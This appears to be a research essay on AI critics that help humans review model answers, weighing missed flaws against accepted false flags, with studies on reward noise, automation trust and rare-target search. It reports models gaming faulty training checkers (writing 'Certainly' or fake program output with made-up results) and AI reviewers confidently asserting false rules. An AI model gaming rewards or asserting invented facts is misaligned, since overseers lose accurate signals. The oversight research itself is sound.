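The developers in these discussions were also defending their own code. They knew what they had meant it to do, which helps in rejecting false flags, and they had a reason to resist criticism, which makes it easier to dismiss correct ones. A contractor who rates a chatbot's answer has neither that knowledge nor that motive, so the rejections on GitHub are poor evidence that contractors resist false flags equally well.

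Some companies are trying to remove false flags before anyone sees them. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes an AI filter, tested on software projects at Atlassian, that looks for review comments that do not fit the code. Its precision and recall were both 0.85. Deleting every comment the filter picked out would remove about 85% of the hallucinated comments, but about 15% of the deleted comments would be sound.

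### Why an argued flag may be harder to reject

A false flag that comes with an argument can contain much that is true. For example, the encryption critique that McAleese and colleagues print contains an unidentified hallucination, but one of its objections is that the program discards the authentication tag, a code that reveals whether somebody has tampered with the message. Discarding the tag is a real weakness. Another objection is that the program imports the library pycryptodome under the name "Crypto" instead of its "preferred" name, "Cryptodome", and could therefore clash with an outdated library called pycrypto.

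The second comment is probably the hallucination. The two libraries can clash, but pycryptodome installs as "Crypto", while "Cryptodome" is the name used by a separate package, pycryptodomex. A reviewer who looked up whether pycrypto is outdated, or whether the libraries clash, would find the critic correct on both points and might well stop before checking the package name, which seems the detail least worth checking but is where the mistake lies.

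Longer arguments take longer to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by the journals' reviewers and some by AI models. One AI criticism, of a method for simulating molecules, quotes the paper, then two lines of its source code, then the documentation of a software library, with a paragraph of interpretation after each. Half of the papers came with 18 or more files of code. The scientists spent 469 hours in total, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. That is enough time to confirm that a quotation is accurate, but often not enough to establish that the conclusion follows from it.

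The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. A reviewer might therefore reasonably learn to trust criticisms that look well supported. Kim and colleagues' study does not show how well supported the incorrect criticisms looked, because the scientists rated the evidence only for criticisms they had already accepted as correct. If a persuasive argument led a scientist to accept an incorrect criticism, the study counted it as correct and overstated the AI models' accuracy.

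Reasons can also make a false flag easier to reject. The developer could point to the check four lines above because the agent had specified which check was supposedly missing. If the agent had only called the code unsafe, the developer would have had to search the whole file for a problem that was not there.

The GitHub data do not show that arguments persuade people. Comments with an explanation had about 41% lower odds of leading to action than comments without one, after Cynthia and colleagues adjusted for length and other features. Most of the unexplained comments concerned documentation, layout or names, which are easy to fix and need little explanation. For comments about functional defects, explanations made no significant difference. Developers acted more often on comments that included a ready-made fix (75.5%) than on those that didn't (64.6%). A fix that takes one click to apply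 makes both correct and false flags easier to accept. But none of these comparisons separates true flags from false ones, so we cannot tell from them whether an explanation or a fix increases errors of commission.

Asking a critic to argue its case also affects how many false flags there are. *HalluJudge* treats them as something to filter out afterwards, but *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) traces some of them to the request itself. Six AI reviewers judged short functions, and they raised more false alarms when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix than when it asked only for a verdict. How much this matters depends on how common bugs are:

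false share of rejections = (1 − *p*) × *a* / [(1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *d*]

The published figures imply that the AI reviewer rejected correct functions at only about 6% of the rate at which it rejected faulty ones. But if one function in ten has a bug, there are nine correct functions for every faulty one, and 34.7% of the rejections are false. If three in ten have a bug, the figure is 12.1%. Under another set of labels for which functions were correct, the two figures are 59.2% and 27.3%. So even with short functions and existing tests, the share of rejections that are false depends heavily on who decides what counts as a flaw.

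The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could show one group of reviewers false flags with the full argument, show a second group the same flags with only the bare claim, and compare how often each group endorses them. A third group would see no flags and serve as the control. The false flags could come from the arguments against correct programs in *FindTheFlaws*. True flags would be worth including too, because an argument that makes people accept more false flags may also stop them from dismissing correct ones.

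In training, a persuasive false flag can do more harm than one rater's ordinary mistake. Different raters' mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a critic may raise the same false objection whenever a certain pattern appears, and each reviewer who accepts it biases the reward model in the same direction. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases of this kind. Using several critics may not prevent this. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers in 3%, so a reviewer who takes agreement between two AI critics as confirmation may be relying on a mistake they share.

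## How the critic's settings trade one error for the other

A developer can make a critic flag more or fewer problems by changing its instructions, its training or how a program chooses among its drafts. A critic that flags more usually catches more real flaws but also reports more false ones, so the reviewer has fewer chances to make errors of omission and more chances to make errors of commission.

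### Counting both errors

Suppose a batch of answers has *F* real flaws and the critic has recall *r* and precision *p*. The critic then flags *Fr* flaws and leaves *F*(1 − *r*) unflagged. If each correct flag concerns a different flaw, there are *Fr*/*p* flags in total, and *Fr*(1 − *p*)/*p* of them are false. The reviewer misses a share *m* of the unflagged flaws (the miss rate) and accepts a share *e* of the false flags (the endorsement rate), so

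omissions = *F*(1 − *r*)*m*

commissions = *Fr* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × *e*

For the earlier batch (*F* = 20, *r* = 60%, *p* = 75%, *m* = 62.5%, *e* = 25%), the formulas give five omissions and one commission, which matches the direct count.

Omissions outnumber commissions when

*m* / *e* > *r*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *r*))

The right-hand side is the number of false flags per unflagged flaw, which equals 1 when precision equals recall. So if a reviewer misses unflagged flaws at the same rate as they accept false flags, they make more omissions than commissions when precision is higher than recall, and fewer when it is lower.

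In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured 83.2% precision and 60% recall for an AI checker of published research papers. One call to the model GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and a second call removes the findings it judges to be false. For every 100 mistakes, the checker would leave 40 unflagged and write about 12 false flags (60 × 16.8 / 83.2). A reader who accepted every false flag would still make more omissions than commissions if they missed more than 30% of the unflagged mistakes.

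The precision and recall figures come from different samples. To measure precision, the researchers examined 316 flags in 60 published papers and confirmed 263. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of five papers that team members had co-written. Real mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones, so the figure of 40 is uncertain. However, at 83.2% precision, false flags would outnumber unflagged mistakes only if recall on real mistakes were also above 83.2%.

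### Better critics and better answers

A critic's precision falls when flaws become rarer, even if the critic does not change, as with the AI reviewers of short functions. Suppose a critic reads 1,000 answers with at most one flaw each and wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones.

| Answers with a flaw | Recall | Unflagged flaws | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 80 | 24 | 83% |
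| 20% | 90% | 20 | 24 | 88% |
| 2% | 90% | 2 | about 29 | 38% |

In the second row, a critic with better recall leaves 60 fewer flaws unflagged and writes just as many false flags. In the third row, the answer model is better, and the critic leaves only two flaws unflagged. It writes slightly more false flags, though, because there are more sound answers for it to flag.

Better critics and better answers both reduce omissions, but neither reduces commissions unless the critic also raises fewer false alarms. If only 2% of 1,000 answers have a flaw, a critic that missed every flaw would leave 20 flawed answers unflagged, fewer than the 29 false flags.

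In practice, a critic's recall and false-alarm rate depend on the answers it reviews. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers and the models that developers train with them. One checker in the survey caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If people use stronger models for harder work, the critic may miss a larger share of the flaws and raise more false alarms. The assumption of one flaw per answer also fails for a large code change, which can contain several flaws even if a strong model wrote it.

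### What current critics miss and wrongly flag

If *f* is the share of sound answers that the critic flags, unflagged flaws and false flags are equally numerous when the share of answers with a flaw is

*f* / (*f* + 1 − *r*)

When flaws are more common than this break-even share, there are more unflagged flaws than false flags.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the project's benchmark tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could read and run the code. Each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The table gives the results for the largest and smallest models, with the break-even shares those results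 imply.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Break-even share of wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 8% |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 11% |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 7% |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | 24% |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 18% |

Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of Django patches that pass the benchmark tests are wrong. Out of 1,000 such patches, Opus at high effort would accept about 76 wrong ones and reject about 48 correct ones, while Haiku at high effort would accept 85 wrong ones and reject 95 correct ones. The rejection rates are imprecise because they come from a small sample. Opus's 6% rate, for example, is based on rejecting two of 35 correct patches.

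Raising the effort setting traded one error for the other with Haiku but not with Opus. Opus caught 12 more wrong patches at high effort than at low without rejecting more correct ones, though each review cost 12 cents instead of 4. Haiku caught eight more wrong patches at medium effort than at low but rejected five more correct ones.

These figures describe verdicts on whole patches, and they probably overstate both unflagged flaws and false flags. Across all models and settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch still described its defect, so a person reading the review would have seen it. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 described a real defect that the project's official fix also has, and only one clearly described a defect that does not occur. The stricter standard may also be too strict, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not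 require what the failing test checks.

Misses were even more dominant in *RPCBench* (2026), which tested whether 11 models would notice a faulty premise in a request for a recommendation. The models wrongly criticized 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%) but detected only 49% of the faulty ones. At those rates, misses outnumber false alarms unless fewer than about 1% of requests are faulty.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the reverse. AI overseers caught at least 99% of planted errors on average, but their false alarm rate rose by 21 percentage points when the work came with a more detailed record of how it was done. They were about as good as before at telling sound work from flawed work, but they rejected work more readily. Some models did not show this shift. The task made errors easy to detect, since each one broke a single criterion and the evidence of it was always on the screen.

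### Force Sampling Beam Search

A developer can also change the balance after training. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT conservative, with high precision but lower recall. They therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, which produces several critiques of the same answer and chooses among them:

1. The program begins the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to quote part of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four different continuations.
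2. A reward model, trained to predict contractors' ratings of critiques, scores all four. The program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from both, deletes the last paragraph if it quotes nothing, and opens another quotation. The critic writes four continuations of each, which makes eight new candidates, and the program again keeps the best two.
4. The process stops after four rounds, with 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. From all of these, the program selects the critique with the highest value of

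   reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one candidate has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. (These scores are invented.)

McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. The developer can therefore choose a balance by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but not highly precise, because it can only choose among critiques the model can write. The reward model also learned from contractors' ratings, so a false flag that contractors find convincing may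 score well and be selected.

How far should a developer raise the bonus? What matters is whether the *additional* flags are correct, rather than the critic's average precision. In the earlier batch, the reviewer missed 62.5% of unflagged flaws but dismissed only 2 of the 12 correct flags (17%). Flagging another real flaw would thus lower the chance of missing it by about 46 percentage points, while another false flag would have a 25% chance of causing a commission. An additional flag reduces the expected number of errors if its chance of being correct is above

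25 / (25 + 46) ≈ 35%

It would be worth adding flags that are much less reliable than the critic's average of 75%, if errors of omission and commission are equally serious and a longer critique does not make the reviewer less careful.

Other critics show the same trade-off. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on finding legal citations that don't support the point they are attached to. The highest recall on the hard cases was 82.7%, but no model combined high recall with few false alarms. A prompt that raised recall also produced more false alarms. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares 15 code-review tools, and ten of them can rank in the top five, depending on how much weight recall gets.

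### Why builders of code reviewers prefer precision

Several developers of AI code reviewers have prioritized precision. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because they expect engineers to bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes another reviewer, whose developers designed the system and its prompts to improve precision.

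Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a flag as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This is positive when the flag's chance of being correct is higher than

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a flag takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. For a bug that would waste an hour if missed, the threshold is 30/80, or 38%. For one that would waste an eight-hour day, it is 30/500, or 6%. The formula therefore supports precision for minor flaws and recall for serious ones. The argument for precision for all flaws depends on false alarms leading people to ignore the critic, an effect that is hard to measure in minutes.

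False flags can be a serious problem when a critic comments freely. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a code review system with a step that deletes a comment only when the code change directly contradicts it. The system had 25–38% precision and 12–20% recall, while two configurations of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had 7–8% precision and 23–29% recall. At the midpoints of these ranges, if there were 100 known issues, Claude Code would find ten more of them than the paper's system but raise about 320 false flags instead of 35. Some of the 320 may be real flaws, because the comparison counts a comment as correct only if it matches a recorded issue.

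Deleting flags can also make a critic look better than it is. Suppose a filter deletes three of the four false flags in the earlier batch and three of the 12 correct ones. Precision rises from 75% to 90%, but recall drops from 60% to 45%. For this reason, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) argues that a precision figure means little unless developers also report how many of the deleted flags were correct.

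Precision also doesn't account for false praise, because it is calculated only from the critic's flags. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* describes an instruction file that referred to a nonexistent directory. A human reviewer had objected to this, but an AI reviewer listed the folder structure as correct. A developer who measured only precision would not have noticed the AI reviewer's mistake.

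The right balance between false alarms and missed errors depends on what the critic is for. *scicode-lint* (2026) checks scientific programs and has 62% precision. Its developer notes that false alarms discourage people from using it, but that a missed error can invalidate a paper. *How Accurate Is AI Code Review?* (Shah, 2026), a guide from the vendor Augment Code, recommends favoring precision when the AI reviewer can block a change and recall when it only gives advice.

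When a checker supplies rewards for training, Trębacz and colleagues reverse their preference and want it to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is over-sensitive. A critic that helps people label training data falls between these two uses. A company can pay its contractors to check every flag, so adoption is less of a worry, but any false flag they accept affects the training data.

### What each error costs in training

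In 2024, McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance of precision and recall was best for RLHF. They wrote that the ideal experiment would collect a separate set of training data for each balance, but this was too expensive.

The closest later evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Rewarding a wrong answer corresponds to an omission, and rejecting a correct one to a commission. In this research, a "positive" is an answer that the checker accepts, rather than an error that a critic flags, so high precision means that few wrong answers earn a reward. A critic needs high recall to achieve the same result.

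Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed what happens when the checker's errors are random. In their model, the result depends on

*J* = 1 − share of wrong answers rewarded − share of correct answers rejected

If *J* is positive, training reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but more slowly. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. Gupta and Joshi's experiments on Python programming reproduced this boundary. The two errors count equally in *J*, but rewarding wrong answers did somewhat more damage in practice. With *J* at 0.3, a model scored 14.6 when most of the errors rewarded wrong answers and 16.0 when most rejected correct ones, compared with 20.8 when it was trained with a perfect checker.

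Training can tolerate a lot of random error in the rewards. In Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learned to write short programs while the researchers reversed the rewards for all its answers to a randomly chosen 20% of problems. It scored within one percentage point of a model trained without reversed rewards, though given the uncertainty, the true loss could be nearly three points.

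However, critics and reviewers make consistent errors, and a model can learn to exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals using deliberately faulty checkers. One checker rewarded any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another rewarded any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker.

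The two words had such different effects because the model learned different habits along with them. Answers that began with "Certainly" still mostly contained correct arithmetic, but rewarding "python" taught the model to write something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result. Across many such triggers, Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. The checker's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted answers that were slightly too high, but not ones that were too low, did more damage than one that accepted both, even though the first checker made fewer errors at the start.

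Consistent rejection of correct answers was much less harmful. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. By analogy, if reviewers always accept a critic's false objection to a particular way of opening a file, the answer model can learn another way, though it loses more if there is no good alternative. Egashira and colleagues note that a model has nothing to learn from in a domain where the checker rejects every answer.

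These experiments used artificial errors, and natural errors can be milder or worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests rewarded some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by about eight points but did not affect accuracy on new problems. In another study, a model scored 51.8 with a checker that often rejected correct answers, and 54.5 when the researchers repaired those errors. Gupta and Joshi also report conflicting advice about whether to favor precision or maximize *J*. They cite Plesner and colleagues in support of precision, but Plesner and colleagues write that their study's design cannot settle that question.

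In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), systematically shifting people's ratings hardly affected the RLHF reward model trained on them, whereas making half of the ratings random reduced its accuracy to 75.7%. A critic that made reviewers equally harsh about every answer would therefore do little harm, but one that made them harsher only about answers with a certain feature would change which answers get the higher ratings.

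Human preference data already contain many such uneven errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a commonly used preference dataset, are unreliable, and notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests. Some of those labels probably reflect differences of taste rather than mistakes.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that omissions are more harmful than commissions in training, at least when the answer model can learn to repeat the flaw that reviewers miss. This evidence comes mainly from small models and simple tasks, so it doesn't establish how much more harmful they are. That matters because there can be far more chances for one error than for the other. In the example where 2% of answers had a flaw, there were two unflagged flaws and about 29 false flags. If reviewers missed the unflagged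 flaws as often as they accepted the false flags, each omission would have to do about 15 times as much harm as a commission for the two totals to be equal.

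## How reviewers change as the critic gets better

The error counts so far treat the miss rate and the endorsement rate as constants, but both probably depend on the critic. A reviewer who has learned that a critic is usually right may spend less time looking for flaws it didn't flag and check its flags less carefully. A better critic gives reviewers fewer chances to make either error, but they may make errors on a larger share of those chances.

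There is one argument that errors of omission will come to dominate as critics improve, and another that errors of commission will. Both depend on claims about how people treat an aid that seldom fails. Much of the evidence comes from research on alarms and on searching images.

### Reliance and compliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had already suggested this distinction as a possibility. **Compliance** means acting on a warning when the system gives one, and **reliance** means taking no precautions while it gives none. A reviewer complies by accepting the critic's flags and relies by passing over whatever it has not flagged. Too much compliance therefore leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance leads to errors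 of omission.

In principle, compliance should depend only on how often flagged answers are really flawed, and reliance only on how often unflagged answers are sound. These two rates can change in different directions. The table uses the three batches of 1,000 answers from the previous section, in which the critic wrongly flags 3% of the sound answers.

| Answers with a flaw | Recall | Unflagged answers that have a flaw | Flagged answers that are sound |
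|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 9.3% | 17% |
| 20% | 90% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 62% |

A sensible reviewer would rely more on the absence of a flag in each successive row. But they would comply with flags most in the second row, where the critic has improved, and much less in the third, where most flags are false because the answers are better.

Real people do not keep the two responses so separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. Some had no aid, some had an aid that was always right, and the rest had one that was right on 60% of trials. One version of the 60% aid gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials and missed no faults, while the other missed 32 of the 40 faults and gave no false alarms. Students knew which kind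 of mistake to expect.

The aid's misses reduced only reliance. Students with the miss-prone aid tracked the target less well, apparently because they were watching the gauge, but they responded to its alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid (0.37 seconds against 0.41). False alarms reduced both reliance and responsiveness to alerts. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alert, and they also tracked the target worse before any alert had sounded. They seem to have been checking the gauge even though this aid never missed a fault.

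If that pattern holds for critics, reviewers will rely on a critic more (and search less themselves) when either its recall or its precision improves, but they will comply more (and accept more of its flags) only when its precision improves. The poor aids were much worse than current critics, though, and each made only one kind of mistake.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested aids that both missed targets and raised false alarms. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of numbers, which they saw for two seconds after a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). For two of the four groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time. The red cue was right 75% of the time in one of these groups and 95% in the other. Only the group with the more accurate red cue relied on the green cue, although the green cue was equally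 trustworthy in both. The published figures imply that this group's aid missed slightly more targets, about 11% against 8%. In the other two groups, whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time did not affect compliance with the red one.

If reviewers behave like these students, a developer who favors precision and filters out a critic's false flags will also make reviewers search less, even if the critic misses as many flaws as before.

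### The argument that omissions will dominate

The argument has three premises:

1. When the critic misses a flaw, nothing prompts the reviewer to look for it.
2. As the critic improves, unflagged flaws become rare, and people search less well for rare things.
3. The flaws that a strong critic leaves unflagged are the hardest to find.

If all three are true, the miss rate climbs toward 100% as the critic improves. But false flags always give the reviewer a specific claim to test.

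The objection to the first premise is that people can search without a prompt, as Dixon's students did. Those with the miss-prone aid went along with it on only 5% of the faults it missed. But they knew it missed most faults, so they had good reason to watch the gauge. A reviewer whose critic misses one flaw in ten has much less reason to search, so this objection weakens as critics improve.

An explicit all-clear may be worse than no message. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), students searched 300 mammograms for cancers, which appeared in 10% of them. A computer aid missed a third of the cancers and flagged a third of the healthy images. When it found no cancer, it displayed nothing in some experiments and "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in others. Participants relied too much on the aid in every version, but they missed fewer cancers when it displayed only alerts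 and used definite wording. A critic that writes "no problems found" might therefore cause more omissions than one that returns an empty critique.

### Do people miss rare flaws?

Research on automated systems directly supports the second premise. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people noticed more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable. Even then, they noticed fewer than people who did the task by hand.

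Research on visual search offers many more measurements, though the searchers usually had no aid. The main finding is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes the experiment that first drew attention to the effect, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

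Professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% of patients to about 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one session and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, though most of those seven were rated highly difficult. The radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, which may have made them more alert, though people might also be expected to take more care with real patients.

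Rarer targets are even harder to catch. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of items that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the table above, the share of unflagged answers that contain a flaw falls from 9.3% to 2.5% and then to 0.2%, which is close to the range where players found only 27% of items.

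Unlike these searchers, people using a critic still see plenty of flaws, because the critic flags them. That might keep them alert, but the baggage game suggests it would not be enough, since players found the common items while missing the rare ones. Reviewers may similarly stop looking for rare kinds of flaw that their critic tends to miss.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It measured sensitivity, which is people's ability to tell images with a target from images without one, separately from the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target. Rarity moved the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. People who search for rare targets therefore become more reluctant to report one, but they do not generally lose the ability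 to recognize them, so "lower vigilance" may be the wrong description. They should also report fewer targets that aren't there. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished and the true shift is smaller.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give an explanation closer to a lapse of vigilance in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. Haste also contributes. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses disappear if they can correct themselves. Haste is a better explanation for misses made with a quick key press than for misses by CriticGPT's reviewers, who typically spent fifty minutes on a critique.

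Laboratory figures may also exaggerate the effect on reviewers of AI answers, who seldom get feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after each image whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people broadened a category as clear examples of it became rare. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a serious flaw might similarly begin to treat trivial points as flaws. However, radiologists do not normally learn at once whether a reading was correct, and they still missed far more cancers in the clinic.

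The second batch in the table has 20 unflagged flaws and 24 false flags, so omissions outnumber commissions if the miss rate is more than 1.2 times the endorsement rate. An effect of the measured size could easily produce that, since misses rose 2.5-fold in the mammography study and about fourfold in the original experiment. The third batch has two unflagged flaws and about 29 false flags, so the miss rate would have to be nearly 15 times the endorsement rate.

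Omissions could also become the more common error while their total number falls. The critic with 90% recall leaves 20 flaws unflagged instead of 80. A reviewer who missed all 20 would still make fewer omissions than one who missed more than 20 of the 80. Searching less can be reasonable when fewer unflagged answers have a flaw, because another search is then worth less. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of attention in which the information people look at depends on its expected value and the effort of getting it.

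### Are the remaining flaws the hardest?

*Errors in visual search* gives some support to the third premise. It finds that people miss clearly visible targets more or less at random but tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. A second look often catches a target missed by chance. If a strong critic leaves only hard-to-see flaws, telling reviewers to be more careful would not help much.

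But this premise supports the argument less than it seems to. Harder flaws are harder to find with or without a critic, so they can raise the miss rate without increasing the critic's omission effect. Unlike the first two premises, which are about omissions the critic causes, the third is mostly about omissions it fails to prevent.

The premise also holds only if flaws that are hard for an AI model to find are hard for people to find too. Missing information is one counterexample, since AI critics overlook it more than people do. Violations of a rule the critic doesn't know could be another.

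### Blind spots shared by the critic and the answer model

A critic may miss a flaw for the same reason that the answer model made it. If two checkers each miss 20% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of them. If they always miss the same flaws, the second checker adds nothing. Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code is often close to the second case. The two models learned from similar data, and without a written specification, the critic can only compare the code with itself.

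Zietsman tested this in March 2026 with small Python functions that each contained a planted bug. In the first experiment, Claude reviewed five functions with textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, and found every bug in all five attempts. The second experiment used code that was wrong only by a profession's conventions. Claude found three of these bugs every time, found another in four of five attempts, and never found the last. That bug was in a function that estimated interest rates along a straight line, where bond markets use a logarithmic method. In all five attempts, Claude objected to a different feature of the function and declared the code correct.

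The third experiment compared four AI reviewers on another five professional rules, with five attempts each:

| Subject of the rule that the code breaks | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The start of the "gas day" in the energy industry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Medical codes allowed as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
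| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The medical rule forbids listing the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, and no model ever flagged the violation. In the aviation code, two numbers were swapped, so it required 45 minutes of reserve fuel for jets and 30 for piston aircraft instead of the reverse. Claude presented the swapped numbers as the official rule in every attempt, which gives a reviewer a false reason to stop checking.

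Detection also depended on small hints. When Zietsman removed an unused line from the gas-day function, Amazon Q's score fell from five to two. The experiments show that several critics can lack knowledge of the same rule, but they do not measure how often a critic shares an answer model's natural mistakes, because the bugs were planted and chosen to test the idea. Two of the four reviewers also used Anthropic models. Newer models may have learned more of these rules, but as Zietsman points out, training data cannot help with a company policy that nobody has published.

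The flaws that remain because of a shared blind spot are not the hardest for every reviewer to find. A hospital's coding specialist could spot the diagnosis error quickly, while a general programmer would probably miss it. Whether the third premise holds therefore depends partly on who reviews the answer.

Blind spots can also lead to commissions. If the answer model and the critic both apply a mistaken rule that jets need 45 minutes of reserve fuel, the code will be wrong and the critic will not flag it. If only the critic applies that rule, it may flag correct code and cite the rule, which sounds official. So choosing a critic from a different developer could reduce omissions but add some commissions.

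### The argument that commissions will dominate

The rival argument also starts from a critic that keeps improving. Reviewers repeatedly find that its flags are right, so they test them less. False flags become so rare that nobody expects them. They also become more plausible, because training and filtering remove the ones that are easy to refute, and many reviewers lack the skill to check the rest. The endorsement rate then climbs toward 100%.

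Two experiments, compared with each other, fit the premise that trust rises as the critic gets better. In Dixon's experiment, 44% of the error-prone aid's alerts were false, and students accepted 35% of those false alerts. In Skitka's, participants followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions from a far more reliable aid. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks were so different.

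Other studies find that trust is slow to rise or does not track reliability. Wiczorek's participants would have found the targets more accurately if they had simply followed the cues. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* concludes that most studies find people using such aids too little. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites some driving-simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers comply less and others in which compliance hardly changed. A critic's precision can also fall as answers improve, which would give reviewers good reason to become more skeptical.

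If false flags become rare, the low-prevalence effect could also make reviewers miss a larger share of them. People want more evidence before they report something rare, so reviewers might accept doubtful flags that they would have rejected from a worse critic. This extrapolates from image searches, and nobody seems to have tested it on critiques.

It is less clear that false flags will become more plausible. A critic that can run programs can attach a failing test to a correct flag, but it will be harder for it to produce one for an invented bug. If critics normally supply such tests, reviewers have reason to doubt a flag that comes without one. However, a test can also fail because it checks for behavior that nobody asked for. Reviewers then have to decide what the request required, which they can't do by running the code.

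*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) illustrates the need for skill. In the study, 12 people with teaching experience rated educational videos with the help of an AI judge. One video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 raters initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI caught the mistake. If it had instead objected to a correct explanation, those raters might have been equally unable to tell that the AI was wrong.

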